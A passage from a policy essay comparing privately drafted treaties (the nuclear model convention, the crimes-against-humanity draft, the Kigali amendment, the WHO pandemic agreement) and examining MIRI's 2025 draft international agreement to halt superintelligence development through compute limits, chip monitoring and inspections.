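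Some of the technical content has also dated. The ceilings put China on a par with Britain and France, but China has since built a much larger arsenal than either. The model includes a promise not to weaken the 1987 American-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which collapsed in 2019. Its physical definitions, such as the threshold of 20 per cent uranium-235 between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium, have lasted better. The annexes could also be updated, since a technical change recommended by the executive council would count as approved unless a member objected within 90 days.

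### The shorter treaty of 2017

Governments came back to the idea of banning nuclear weapons through a campaign about what the weapons do to people. Afina, Borrie and colleagues (2017), in *Negotiation of a Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty*, trace the campaign from the NPT's 2010 review conference, which voiced deep concern at the humanitarian consequences of nuclear war. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on the subject in 2013 and 2014. The number of states signing a joint statement rose from 34 in October 2012 to 155 two years later.

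Supporters then had to choose between a full convention like the model and a short treaty that would ban the weapons and leave their destruction for later. Article 36 (2014), a British campaign group, argued that a ban was consistent with a full convention and could provide a framework for elimination.

*Taking forward multilateral nuclear disarmament negotiations* (United Nations, 2016), the report of a UN working group, sets out the reasoning on the options. Many states supported a comprehensive convention with a phased programme, as in the model. But the group heard that states without nuclear weapons would struggle to write detailed rules for dismantling them, and that such a convention could be effective only if the nuclear-armed states took part. Those states had stayed away from the group. Supporters of a short ban considered it the most viable option because talks could start and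 the treaty could enter into force without universal support.

The group recommended negotiations on a ban by 68 votes to 22, with 19 abstentions. A committee of the General Assembly approved a resolution to start them by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance*. Elayne Whyte Gómez, the Costa Rican ambassador who presided over the talks, compiled the first draft from the views that states had expressed in March 2017 and circulated it in May.

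Whyte Gómez kept control of the wording. Delegations could suggest language, but she preferred that they exchange views rather than draft in committee. She issued a second full draft on 27 June and a third on 3 July, after Ireland, Chile and Thailand had led informal talks on particular articles. Smaller delegations worried that they could not follow several talks at once. On 7 July the conference adopted the treaty by 122 votes to one, with the Netherlands voting against and Singapore abstaining.

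The table compares the 2007 model with United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017).

| Subject | Model convention | Treaty of 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | Development, testing, production, stockpiling, transfer, use and threats of use, plus delivery vehicles and funding for weapons research | The same main bans, with nothing separate on delivery vehicles or research funding |
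| First declaration | Within 30 days, with locations and a detailed inventory | Within 30 days, on whether the state has or had the weapons, or hosts another state's |
| Destruction | Five phases over fifteen years, with warhead ceilings | A deadline that the members' first meeting would set, and a plan for each state |
| Checking | A new agency with challenge inspections | An authority that members would designate later, and IAEA safeguards |
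| Individuals | Criminal liability, a duty to report violations, protection for informants | States must prevent and punish violations by people under their jurisdiction |
| Victims of use and testing | No separate article | Medical and other help, and environmental clean-up |
| Cost of destruction | Nuclear powers "shall" pay | States with the weapons "should" pay |
| Entry into force | At least 65 states, including all those with nuclear weapons | Any 50 states |
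| Leaving | Not allowed | Twelve months' notice |

The governments kept the model's prohibitions but dropped most of the provisions for carrying them out. The states that knew how to dismantle a warhead were absent, so any timetable or inspection rule would have been guesswork. The article on victims reflects the humanitarian campaign of the preceding years. Delegations still disagreed about withdrawal at the end of the negotiations, and some wanted the treaty, like the model, to include no right to leave.

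It is hard to tell how much of the 2017 treaty's wording came from the private draft. The lists of banned activities are similar, but NTI notes that the 2007 model itself followed the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which the 2017 negotiators also knew well. The model more clearly influenced governments' decision about whether to negotiate a full convention. Costa Rica and Malaysia had submitted it to an earlier UN working group in 2013, so by 2016 officials could see in detail what a full convention would involve, and many concluded that they could not negotiate one without the nuclear powers.

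The short text had a drawback, because although the treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021, none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it. NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* reports opponents' view that the treaty is divisive and could undermine the NPT. By September 2025 it had 74 parties and 25 further signatories, according to Beyond Nuclear's *Majority of the world now signed on to TPNW*. Its first review conference is scheduled for 30 November to 4 December 2026, according to Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (2025). The model would have bound every nuclear power from its first day in force, but its rules would have let any one of them keep it from taking general effect indefinitely.

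### A convention on crimes against humanity

Genocide and war crimes have had their own treaties since the 1940s, but crimes against humanity have none. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, defines them for that court but does not create a general duty for states to prevent these crimes or to help one another prosecute them.

Crimes against humanity had no treaty of their own when Leila Sadat, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, began a project in 2008 to draft one. Her steering committee of seven international lawyers published a *Proposed International Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of Crimes Against Humanity* in 2010. It had 27 articles and six annexes, and it took its definition of the crimes from the Rome Statute.

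The project reached governments through the UN's International Law Commission. The General Assembly elects the commission's 34 members from all regions, and they serve as individuals, not as government delegates. The commission took up the subject in 2014 and appointed one of its members, the American lawyer Sean Murphy, to prepare drafts. It sent a first version to governments for comment in 2017 and finished 15 draft articles and an annex in 2019.

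The commission knew of Sadat's text but wrote its own. Both drafts rely on the Rome Statute's definition and on older UN treaties against crime, so similar wording does not prove that the commission copied from her. Her text provided for a body to monitor compliance, whereas the commission left that question to governments. The commission's draft also omitted the usual final clauses, including the one on entry into force, so it has expert authority but is not a complete treaty.

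The General Assembly's legal committee, the Sixth Committee, then discussed the articles for five years. Mexico and The Gambia led a resolution to call a negotiating conference, and CIVICUS Lens' *In the works* gives a campaigner's count of 97 co-sponsors in November 2024. Russia proposed an amendment on behalf of itself, North Korea and Nicaragua, according to the United Nations report on the committee's work. Richard Dicker of Human Rights Watch told the Associated Press, in a story Newsday carried, that Russia's proposals had put the completion of a treaty in doubt.

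The committee approved the resolution by consensus. Washington University in St. Louis' *Crimes Against Humanity News* praised the "skillful leadership" of Mexico and The Gambia. An earlier United Nations draft had scheduled the conference for 2027 and 2028, but the adopted version postponed both sessions by a year, possibly as one of the concessions needed to reach consensus.

The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 4 December 2024. It calls for three weeks of negotiation in early 2028 and three more in 2029 "to elaborate and conclude a legally binding instrument". A preparatory committee met from 19 to 30 January 2026 and elected Declan Smyth of Ireland as its chair. Xinhua reported in *Preparatory Committee For UN Conference On Crimes Against Humanity Opens 1st Session* that opposition from Russia and others delayed the choice of the committee's other officers.

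Delegates spent much of the session discussing the commission's articles, including the definitions of the crimes and what states would have to do. REDRESS's *A Promising Start* describes the articles as the basis for the negotiations. Governments had until 30 April 2026 to propose amendments. Under the United Nations timetable, the Secretary-General is due to put a compiled text before the committee's second session, from 12 to 15 April 2027. Even if the conference keeps to its schedule, it will finish about nineteen years after Sadat's committee published its draft.

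### How a private text gains official standing

A privately drafted treaty reaches governments most quickly through a sponsoring state. The sponsor does not have to be powerful. Costa Rica, which has no army, circulated the nuclear model to every UN member within seven months of its publication. But circulation gives a text only a document number and a place in the archive, and no government has to respond to it. The nuclear model had this status for two decades without becoming the basis of a negotiation.

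An expert body with a mandate can do more, because states have already agreed to consider its work. The International Law Commission's articles went to the Sixth Committee automatically and became the starting text for the 2026 talks. But private authors lose control of the text, since the commission decides what to keep and has no duty to credit them. The route is also slow. The commission took five years, and the Sixth Committee took another five to agree on a conference.

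Negotiators can also borrow from a private draft without any formal step. Governments at the 2028 conference could copy Sadat's monitoring body into an amendment, and the wording would become official as soon as a delegation proposed it. In 2001, the UN Security Council took wording from a treaty that was not yet in force and made it binding at once. Borrowing is the only one of these routes that could work within days, so it is the most likely route for a private AI draft, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's, if governments want one in an emergency. It also gives the drafters the least say over which provisions are kept.

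### The case for and against private drafters

Critics can fairly object that nobody elected the drafters and nobody can dismiss them. A diplomat who agrees to a harmful clause answers to a minister, who may lose office over it, while a professor who drafts one risks little more than criticism. The drafters may also influence the outcome long before governments vote, because delegates tend to argue about the text in front of them and may never raise what it omits.

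A related problem is that the organisations behind the nuclear model all wanted abolition. IALANA, INESAP and IPPNW, the lawyers', scientists' and physicians' groups, published the revised text in *Securing our Survival: The Case for a Nuclear Weapons Convention* (2007). Having some members play sceptics probably exposed weak arguments, but unlike a government's negotiators, those members had no naval secrets to protect. The brackets and missing annex suggest the drafters knew they had to leave much for the nuclear powers to settle.

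A draft can also reflect the legal assumptions of the place where its authors work. Sadat's project was based at an American law school, and its steering committee included lawyers from Europe, Africa and the Americas but none from Asia, although the project consulted many more experts. The project took its definition from the Rome Statute, which China, India, Russia and the United States have not joined. The International Law Commission, which has an official mandate and members from every region, used the same definition, so governments that reject the International Criminal Court may object to the wording whoever proposes it.

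The main reply is that private drafters cannot bind anyone. States decide whether to read the text, sponsor it, rewrite it or ignore it. The 2017 negotiators replaced the model treaty's agency and timetable with a few paragraphs, dropped the duty to inform on one's own government, and added an article on victims. Official drafting does not guarantee acceptance either. The General Assembly authorised the 2017 talks, yet Afina and colleagues report that many of the states outside the treaty reject the legitimacy of the process that produced it.

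Defenders can also argue that private drafting spares governments the early work. Private groups spent months on the nuclear model and years on the crimes against humanity text, when few governments would have assigned officials to either. If the drafts had led nowhere, states would have lost nothing. Governments also learned which parts were difficult without having to take a position on them, a benefit that Wilkinson and colleagues claim for drafting AI agreements in calm conditions.

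These replies are strongest when governments have time to use their control. For the 2017 treaty, a working group spent 30 meetings on the options before governments held about four weeks of formal talks, and the text went through several drafts. In September 2001, by contrast, the Security Council adopted its resolution on terrorist financing in a three-minute public meeting. If ministers first saw a private draft during a similar crisis, they would have the same legal right to rewrite it but little chance to do so. To answer the accountability objection, private drafters would therefore have to bring their text to a sponsor or an expert body well before any emergency and accept the changes that governments make.

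## Draft treaties that met public opposition

Bringing a private draft to governments early also gives its opponents time to organise, and governments face the same problem when they publish their own drafts. Two recent agreements came out of long negotiations over public texts. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 limits hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. The pandemic agreement of 2025 sets out how countries should prepare for new diseases and share the means to fight them.

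### The first HFC proposals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has almost eliminated the main gases that damage the ozone layer. Manufacturers replaced many of them with HFCs, which do not harm ozone, but most HFCs warm the climate far more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. On 3 May 2009, Micronesia and Mauritius, island states with much to lose from rising seas, proposed limiting HFCs under the protocol (IISD, 2009).

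*Draft decisions and proposed amendments to the Montreal Protocol* (2009), a UN Environment Programme paper, contains the islands' text. Under it, countries would freeze their use of HFCs in 2012 at their average for 2004 to 2006, then cut it in steps to 10 per cent of that average by 2030, with special provisions for developing countries. The islands left most of the dates and percentages in square brackets for negotiation. They recommended a "start and strengthen" approach, because the protocol lets members tighten an existing limit without ratifying it again.

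The United States, Canada and Mexico submitted their own version that September. UNEP's addendum to their version (2009) records that they called it a "clarification or supplement" to the islands' proposal, which had met the year's deadline for amendments. Two small island states had made the first proposal, although Wilkinson and colleagues, who use Kigali as their model for an off-the-shelf agreement, credit the United States with leading the draft. The North American version was an opening position that the three countries kept revising.

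Both texts put the limits in a new Article 2J and the list of gases in a new Annex F. The North American annex gave each gas a number for its warming effect compared with carbon dioxide, so a country could meet a single overall limit by cutting whichever HFCs it found easiest to replace. HFCs already came under the UN's climate treaties, so another article kept members' duties under those treaties in force.

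### Six years of refusal

Support grew quickly. According to *Recent International Developments Under the Montreal Protocol*, an American account of the talks, 41 countries signed a declaration on HFCs in 2009, 91 signed one in 2010 and 108 had signed by November 2011. But in practice the protocol's members decide by consensus, so a few determined opponents could block an amendment. IGSD, a Washington environmental group that supported the islands, lists Argentina, Brazil, India, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states as longtime opponents (IGSD 2016).

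The sponsors hoped to begin negotiating at the 2011 meeting in Bali. IISD reports that India, China, Argentina and some others kept the proposals out of a contact group, the smaller meeting where delegates work on a text. The members discussed an amendment every year without agreeing on one.

The opponents objected because their people were only beginning to buy air conditioners in large numbers, so a limit based on their use of the gas in 2004 to 2006 would have been very low. Countries with extremely hot summers doubted that the substitutes would work there. Some governments also argued that a gas harmless to ozone should be dealt with in the climate talks.

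Attitudes shifted between 2013 and 2015. In 2013 the American and Chinese presidents agreed to work together on HFCs. In April 2015 India submitted its own proposal, which the Shakti Foundation, an Indian energy nonprofit, describes as the first sign that India would accept a phase-down under the protocol. The 54 countries of the Africa group also declared their support that year. In November 2015, in Dubai, the members agreed to negotiate an amendment during 2016.

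The table compares the 2009 North American draft, India's 2015 draft, and the result. India's figures come from the Shakti Foundation, the American trade publication ACHR News (*Montreal Protocol Amendment Would Phase Down HFCs in India*), and the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth (*Differentiated and legally binding*).

| Subject | North American draft, 2009 | Indian draft, 2015 | Kigali Amendment, 2016 |
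|---|---|---|---|
| Developed countries: baseline years | 2004–06 | 2013–15 | 2011–13 |
| Developed countries: first limit | 2013 | 2016 | 2019 |
| Developed countries: down to 15 per cent | 2033 | 2035 | 2036 |
| Developing countries: baseline years | 2004–06 | 2028–30 | 2020–22, or 2024–26 for a slower group |
| Developing countries: first limit | 2016 | 2031 | 2024, or 2028 for the slower group |
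| Developing countries: final level | 15 per cent in 2043 | 15 per cent in 2050 | 20 per cent in 2045, or 15 per cent in 2047 for the slower group |

The final levels hardly changed for developed countries. For developing countries, the most important change was to the baseline, the past use from which a country calculates its cuts. HFC use was growing by about 15 per cent a year when the islands made their proposal, so moving the baseline from 2004–06 to the 2020s allowed developing countries to use far more HFCs, even though the percentages looked much the same.

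The 2009 draft's annex, which listed gases and their warming values, needed less revision than its dates. Governments removed three gases, including two new substitutes with almost no warming effect, and kept the draft's values for the rest. Compute thresholds in an AI treaty are unlikely to last as well, because they do not measure a fixed physical property.

### What moved the opponents

Part of the bargain was money from the protocol's Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs that developing countries face when they change technology. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 October 2016* (2016), a diary of the Kigali meeting, gives an expert panel's estimates for the rival proposals. The North American timetable would have prevented emissions in developing countries equal to about 76 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050 and cost the fund $3.4 billion to $5.3 billion.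 India's would have prevented about a third as much at nearly three times the cost, probably because more factories would have switched to HFCs first and then had to switch again.

These estimates showed that India's slower timetable was also more expensive for donors, so they had a reason to pay for a faster one. *2016's Biggest Climate Win Achieved*, an account by the American environmental group NRDC, reports that developed countries promised additional money for the fund. Some of these countries, along with private philanthropies, also offered early finance for more efficient equipment.

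Separate timetables settled most of the remaining disagreements. India accepted a first limit in 2028 instead of 2031 and a baseline four years earlier than it had wanted. China had long bargained alongside India under the protocol, but in Kigali it accepted earlier dates than India's. Dialogue Earth's *Coolants that warm Earth on way out finally* reports that the United States agreed to India's later baseline only after John Kerry, the secretary of state, met the Indian environment minister twice on the last Friday of the talks. IISD's *Parties Amend Montreal Protocol to Address HFCs* lists the Gulf states, Iran, Iraq and Pakistan with India in the slower group. Countries with very hot climates also received an exemption, which negotiators had agreed to in principle that April.

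Substitutes had also improved, and American companies that made them supported a phase-down because it would enlarge their market. The US government could therefore press for limits without fighting its own industry. If it proposed limits on AI training, it would have to oppose some of the country's most valuable companies.

The members adopted the amendment on the morning of 15 October 2016, after talking through the night. No sudden disaster caused the change. The nearest thing to a policy window was momentum from the Paris climate agreement, which governments had adopted ten months before. Ministers in Kigali warned that failure might damage its credibility.

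Kigali therefore only partly supports the claim that a ready draft speeds up agreement. The members finished less than a year after agreeing to negotiate, and the 2009 drafts supplied the structure. But they took more than six years to agree to negotiate, and the text was never dormant because its sponsors reintroduced it year after year. The protocol also had nearly universal membership, its own experts, a fund and four earlier amendments, all advantages that an AI agreement would lack.

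### A pandemic agreement without a reserve text

WHO members had no draft ready when COVID-19 began. Their existing rules, the International Health Regulations, dealt with reporting outbreaks and did not oblige anyone to share vaccines. The negotiators had to start from the beginning, in public:

- December 2021: a special session of the World Health Assembly, the meeting of WHO's members, sets up a negotiating body.
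- February 2023: the body publishes its "zero draft", a first full text for discussion.
- May 2024: negotiators miss their deadline, and the assembly gives them up to another year.
- 19 May 2025: a committee approves the agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions.
- 20 May 2025: the full assembly adopts it by consensus.

The agreement was still incomplete because its members had left the hardest subject, a system for sharing pathogens and the products that companies develop from them, to an annex due in May 2026. Countries with outbreaks would share samples and genetic data, and in return WHO would receive vaccines, tests and drugs to distribute. KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo'* (2026), an American public radio report, says that countries secured the votes only by putting off the most contentious details.

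Poorer countries want guaranteed access to vaccines before they share pathogen data, because rich countries bought enough of the first COVID-19 vaccines to cover their own populations several times over. Some propose a database open only to users who have signed a contract with WHO, which already runs a similar exchange for influenza viruses. Rich countries accept that 20 per cent of the vaccines made in a pandemic emergency should go to WHO, but they object to requiring contracts for access to the data because they expect this to slow research. They can point to January 2020, when Chinese scientists put the genome of the new virus in a public database and vaccine developers could start work almost at once.

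James Love, who runs the nonprofit Knowledge Ecology International, suggests leaving the data open and attaching the conditions to sales of the finished products. Sangeeta Shashikant, a legal adviser to the Third World Network, a nonprofit that supports developing countries, thinks those countries would then lose their leverage, since a company that already had the data could refuse to sign. The two sides disagree about when poorer countries can still bargain, and a compromise on wording will not easily resolve that.

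The negotiators missed the May 2026 deadline and now aim for May 2027. In September 2026 they were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", and some delegations saw no reason to rush, according to Ramakrishnan's report for the Third World Network, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). The November session produced "significant progress" but no final text, according to the co-chair's statement in an AFP story, *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (Boursorama, 2026). Three more sessions are due between January and March 2027.

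Deutschlandfunk's *WHO-Chef Tedros fordert Ratifizierung von Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) explains that no state can ratify the WHO pandemic agreement until negotiators settle its annex. They have not finished the talks despite an Ebola epidemic in Congo.

Chatham House's advice to leave enforcement and burden-sharing in an AI agreement for later is risky. WHO's members did much the same with vaccine sharing, which helped them adopt an agreement, but eighteen months later they could not use it. Another pandemic might push them to finish the annex on vaccine sharing quickly. Countries with vaccines and countries with samples would then be bargaining while people died, which they had hoped to avoid.

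### The sovereignty campaign

Governments argued over vaccines and data, but a separate public campaign opposed any agreement at all. It mainly claimed that the agreement would let WHO order lockdowns and compulsory vaccination. In March 2023, weeks after the zero draft came out, the businessman Elon Musk told his followers that countries should not cede authority to WHO. In May 2024, all 49 Republican senators urged President Biden to withdraw his support.

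The claim that the agreement would let WHO impose lockdowns or vaccination is false. Article 22 says that nothing in the agreement lets WHO do either, and even *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), from Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement, acknowledges this. Rebel News has a better complaint, which is that Canada's cabinet could ratify the signed treaty without a vote after putting it before Parliament for at least 21 sitting days. That is a reasonable objection to Canadian procedure, but no change to the agreement's wording could resolve it.

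The campaign reached some governments. Slovakia, whose prime minister opposed the agreement, asked for the committee vote in May 2025. No country voted against the agreement. Slovakia abstained, along with Bulgaria, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Italy, Jamaica, the Netherlands, Paraguay, Poland and Russia, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025). Italy's health minister cited national sovereignty in public health.

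The most damaging refusal came from the United States. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered the country to withdraw from WHO and stop taking part in the talks. The withdrawal took effect a year later, and the United States also rejected the 2024 changes to the International Health Regulations. It has since offered individual countries health aid in exchange for pathogen data. Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute told KBIA that these deals were "like termites in the wood of the house that we're trying to build", since a country that has already traded its data for aid has less reason to share it through WHO.

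The published draft probably did not cause the American refusal. In his order, Trump criticized WHO's handling of COVID-19 and the size of American payments, and he had already tried to withdraw the United States in 2020, before the negotiations began.

### Does a published draft create opponents?

Publishing the HFC proposals almost certainly did not create the opposition to them, since India would have faced the same costs under a text it first saw in 2016. Publishing early let the sponsors learn who objected and why, and gave them time to estimate costs, arrange money and write an exemption for hot countries. It also prompted India to state its demands in a form that others could compare and negotiate. But opponents also gained from the delay, because each year without an amendment allowed unrestricted growth. In Bali they used their early knowledge of the proposals to prevent talks on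 them.

The campaign against the pandemic treaty is a harder case because its supporters were not seeking better terms. In 2022, more than 150,000 people in Britain signed a parliamentary petition demanding a referendum before the government signed any WHO pandemic treaty. They were objecting to the idea of a treaty, since the zero draft did not yet exist. According to the chief negotiator, American objections to the biological weapons protocol also came before the full draft.

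Publication may still have made the campaign larger. Each draft gave campaigners new clauses to quote, and some people who read about them would otherwise never have heard of the talks. This effect may have been substantial, since the campaign can't be compared with one against a secret draft. But negotiators who knew what the public feared could put an explicit denial into Article 22. This gave supporters an easy answer to the claim about lockdowns, although the claim continued to circulate.

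How useful early publication is therefore depends on what the opponents want. India wanted time and money, which the other governments could give. A later baseline would not satisfy campaigners who want no treaty, but hiding the text would probably not have persuaded them either. For AI, some objections from developers and the Chinese government concern costs, secrets and inspections, which drafters could at least try to accommodate. The US government's rejection of centralised international control is closer to the campaigners' position.

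### Keeping a draft confidential

Secret drafts are attractive mainly because surprise leaves opponents little time to organise. Secrecy also lets officials test ideas that would embarrass them at home. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend using diplomatic back-channels "away from political pressures and scrutiny" during a crisis, and note that the Kigali negotiators held informal discussions where countries could speak without committing to an official position.

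In Kigali, however, only some of the bargaining was private. The proposals had been public for years, and the delegate from Mauritius praised the openness of the final week. The ministers who met privately on the last day were arguing over a few dates in a text that others had already read.

Governments that kept the text itself secret have fared worse. The United States, the European Union, Japan and others negotiated the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, on copyright and fake goods, largely in private from 2008. Drafts leaked, and the secrecy became one of the main arguments against the treaty. After the EU signed it, large protests broke out in Europe, and in July 2012 the European Parliament rejected it by 478 votes to 39. The negotiators had dropped some of the provisions that alarmed people most, but much of the public no longer trusted their account of what was left.

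The case also shows that surprise achieves little when a treaty needs ratification. Secrecy can help governments adopt a text before opponents organise, but parliaments then take months or years to approve it, which gives opponents time to act. Surprise would be more useful at the UN Security Council, whose decisions can bind states without ratification. But in September 2001 the Council acted within days using wording that had long been public.

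A hidden draft also has fewer readers to find its mistakes. The HFC sponsors at first calculated each country's limit from its use of both HFCs and the older gases that HFCs were replacing. Hydrocarbons21's *North America and Micronesia submit new proposals to reduce HFCs* reports that a later version used only the older gases for developing countries, because some had poor records of their HFC use. An AI draft has more room for such errors, since its drafters must guess what developers can measure and what inspectors can verify.

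For most reserve texts, it seems better to publish the draft and keep the bargaining positions private. A government can put a compute threshold in square brackets, as the islands did with their dates, without revealing how far it would move. Academics and campaigners have even less to gain from secrecy, because they have no negotiating position to protect. Their main risk is that opponents will use the published draft to attack the idea before any government has agreed to defend it.

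## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft AI agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published its draft AI agreement in full in November 2025, with a commentary on each article. The agreement would stop every country from building superintelligence, which MIRI defines as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades.

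Four members of MIRI's technical governance team wrote the draft. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that world leaders will need "prepared measures for negotiation and rapid adoption" once they decide to act. MIRI's later and much shorter *Summary* lists "an alarming crisis or near miss" among the things that might lead them to act.

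### What the drafters claim for it

Scher and colleagues describe the numbers in their draft as guesses and leave many definitions to annexes they have not written. They say that governments should negotiate the real wording with expert advice, probably as several agreements instead of one. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an undated and apparently earlier version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a blunter disclaimer: "We are not policymakers and we are not well-versed in international law."

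The November text does not explain how states would sign or ratify the agreement, or how many must do so before it enters into force, although several deadlines run from the date it enters into force. Governments could copy such clauses from other treaties, but they would still have to decide whether the limits should begin once the United States and China had ratified, or wait for others. The draft also lacks a clause on provisional application, under which chip inspections could start while parliaments were still debating ratification.

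According to Scher and colleagues, neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to halt AI development. MIRI's summary describes a path to adoption but names no government sponsor and does not discuss industry's response. Like any model treaty, the draft needs a state or an official expert body to bring it into formal talks.

### Purpose and control (Articles I to III)

The drafters modelled Article I on the first article of the NPT, in which the nuclear powers promise not to help others acquire nuclear weapons. MIRI's version is more demanding and would require each member to refrain from developing superintelligence, prevent anyone on its territory from doing so, and help, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to stop it elsewhere.

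Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test whether a model meets that definition. The article therefore presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so in practice those limits define the offence.

Under Article III, an Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It would make decisions by consensus and oversee a Coalition Technical Body, which would coordinate inspections and update the technical rules. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a compute threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

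The version on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website had a much broader council of fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. Most of its decisions needed only a majority. A yearly conference of all members set policy. Scher and colleagues defend the smaller council by arguing that fewer members can change the rules faster, and that the United States and China would have outsized influence in any case.

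The November draft's main numbers are:

| Subject | Limit or deadline |
|---|---|
| Training runs that need approval | Above 10²² FLOP |
| Ban on further training of existing models | Above 10²³ FLOP |
| Ban on new training runs | Above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Chips that must be in a declared facility | Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 |
| Registering and gathering these chips | Within 120 days of entry into force |
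| Updating the register | Every 90 days |
| Notice before moving AI chips | 14 days |
| Access for a challenge inspection | Within 24 hours, at most 20 inspections a year in each country |
| Reply to another member's complaint | Within 5 days |
| Review conference | Every 3 years |
| Notice of withdrawal | 12 months |

### Training limits (Article IV)

The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is below what leading developers already use to train models. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about three times as much, and according to MIRI's summary, OpenAI's GPT-4 used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling. The agreement would let people keep running these models, partly because the weights of many are public and no government could recall them. It would limit further training of these models to 10²³ FLOP.

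A developer planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit its code and data beforehand. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would then each have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could exempt safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling.

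Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set a low limit on training compute to leave a margin for better training methods. They cite as one precedent the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships to get below agreed limits.

### Chips (Articles V to VII)

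The training limits depend on knowing where the chips are. Members would have to house every cluster above the 16-chip limit in facilities open to inspection. Private owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of small clusters might have to move them into a bigger centre and use them remotely.

The drafters chose 16 chips because a cluster that size would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. At that rate, a group with a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring could break the 10²³ limit on further training of existing models in about ten weeks.

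Small clusters would also be difficult to find. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. The draft agreement's limit is well below 100 chips, so governments would have to rely on sales records, mandatory reporting and informants.

Article VI extends monitoring to chip factories. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The drafters consider monitoring feasible because AI chip production depends on so few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that TSMC needs. The drafters acknowledge that China has its own emerging supply chain.

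Taiwan's status is awkward for an agreement that China would help run. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan accept inspections without becoming a member, as it does for its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

Under Article VII, inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work to check what the chips are doing. They could also slow the connections between chips, because training a model needs much faster connections than running a finished one. Owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check. The drafters think secure remote monitoring built into the chips is two to five years away, so at first inspectors would need constant physical access.

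### Research and inspections (Articles VIII to XI)

Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on better AI chips and on ways to spread training over many unmonitored sites. Members could not fund, publish or teach any research that the technical body had prohibited. Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they fear that without these limits, better methods would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous.

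To enforce this, Article IX would have each member set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in laboratories. The drafters estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough to track many of them. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and the drafters acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could work on a new approach unnoticed. This is probably the hardest part of the agreement to enforce.

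Article X lets any member request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, but the council must approve it by consensus. As long as the council consists of the United States and China, each can block an inspection of its own territory. Under the privately drafted nuclear weapons convention of 2007, inspections would have gone ahead unless the council stopped them. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* version required only a majority to approve an inspection.

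Scher and colleagues rely on American and Chinese intelligence to help detect violations. Both countries would run their own verification, members would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites, and whistleblowers would receive protection and asylum. These measures would probably reveal a large secret data centre, but they would work less well inside a military base, where the drafters expect intelligence services to struggle.

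Under Article XI, the council decides whether a member has broken the agreement. Here too, requiring consensus would let the United States or China block a finding against itself.

### Outsiders and withdrawal (Articles XII to XV)

Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. Members would also need permission to sell those countries any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or finer, including smartphone chips. Joining would restore access, under monitoring, which gives most governments a strong reason to join.

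Article XII authorises "Protective Actions". If a member has credible evidence that a state or group, inside or outside the agreement, is building superintelligence or is about to, the member may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. Except in emergencies, it must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its reasons and stop when the threat ends, and the other members promise not to retaliate.

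Article XIII lets the technical body test new models to see whether the thresholds need changing, and Article XIV lets the council amend the agreement by consensus. Under Article XV the agreement has no end date. A member can leave if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests, but during the year's notice it must hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. It also remains a possible target of Protective Actions. The drafters found no older treaty with exit terms this strict. These terms might deter a country with few chips, but the United States and China would have to give up most of their AI industry to leave, and nobody could easily force them to give it up.

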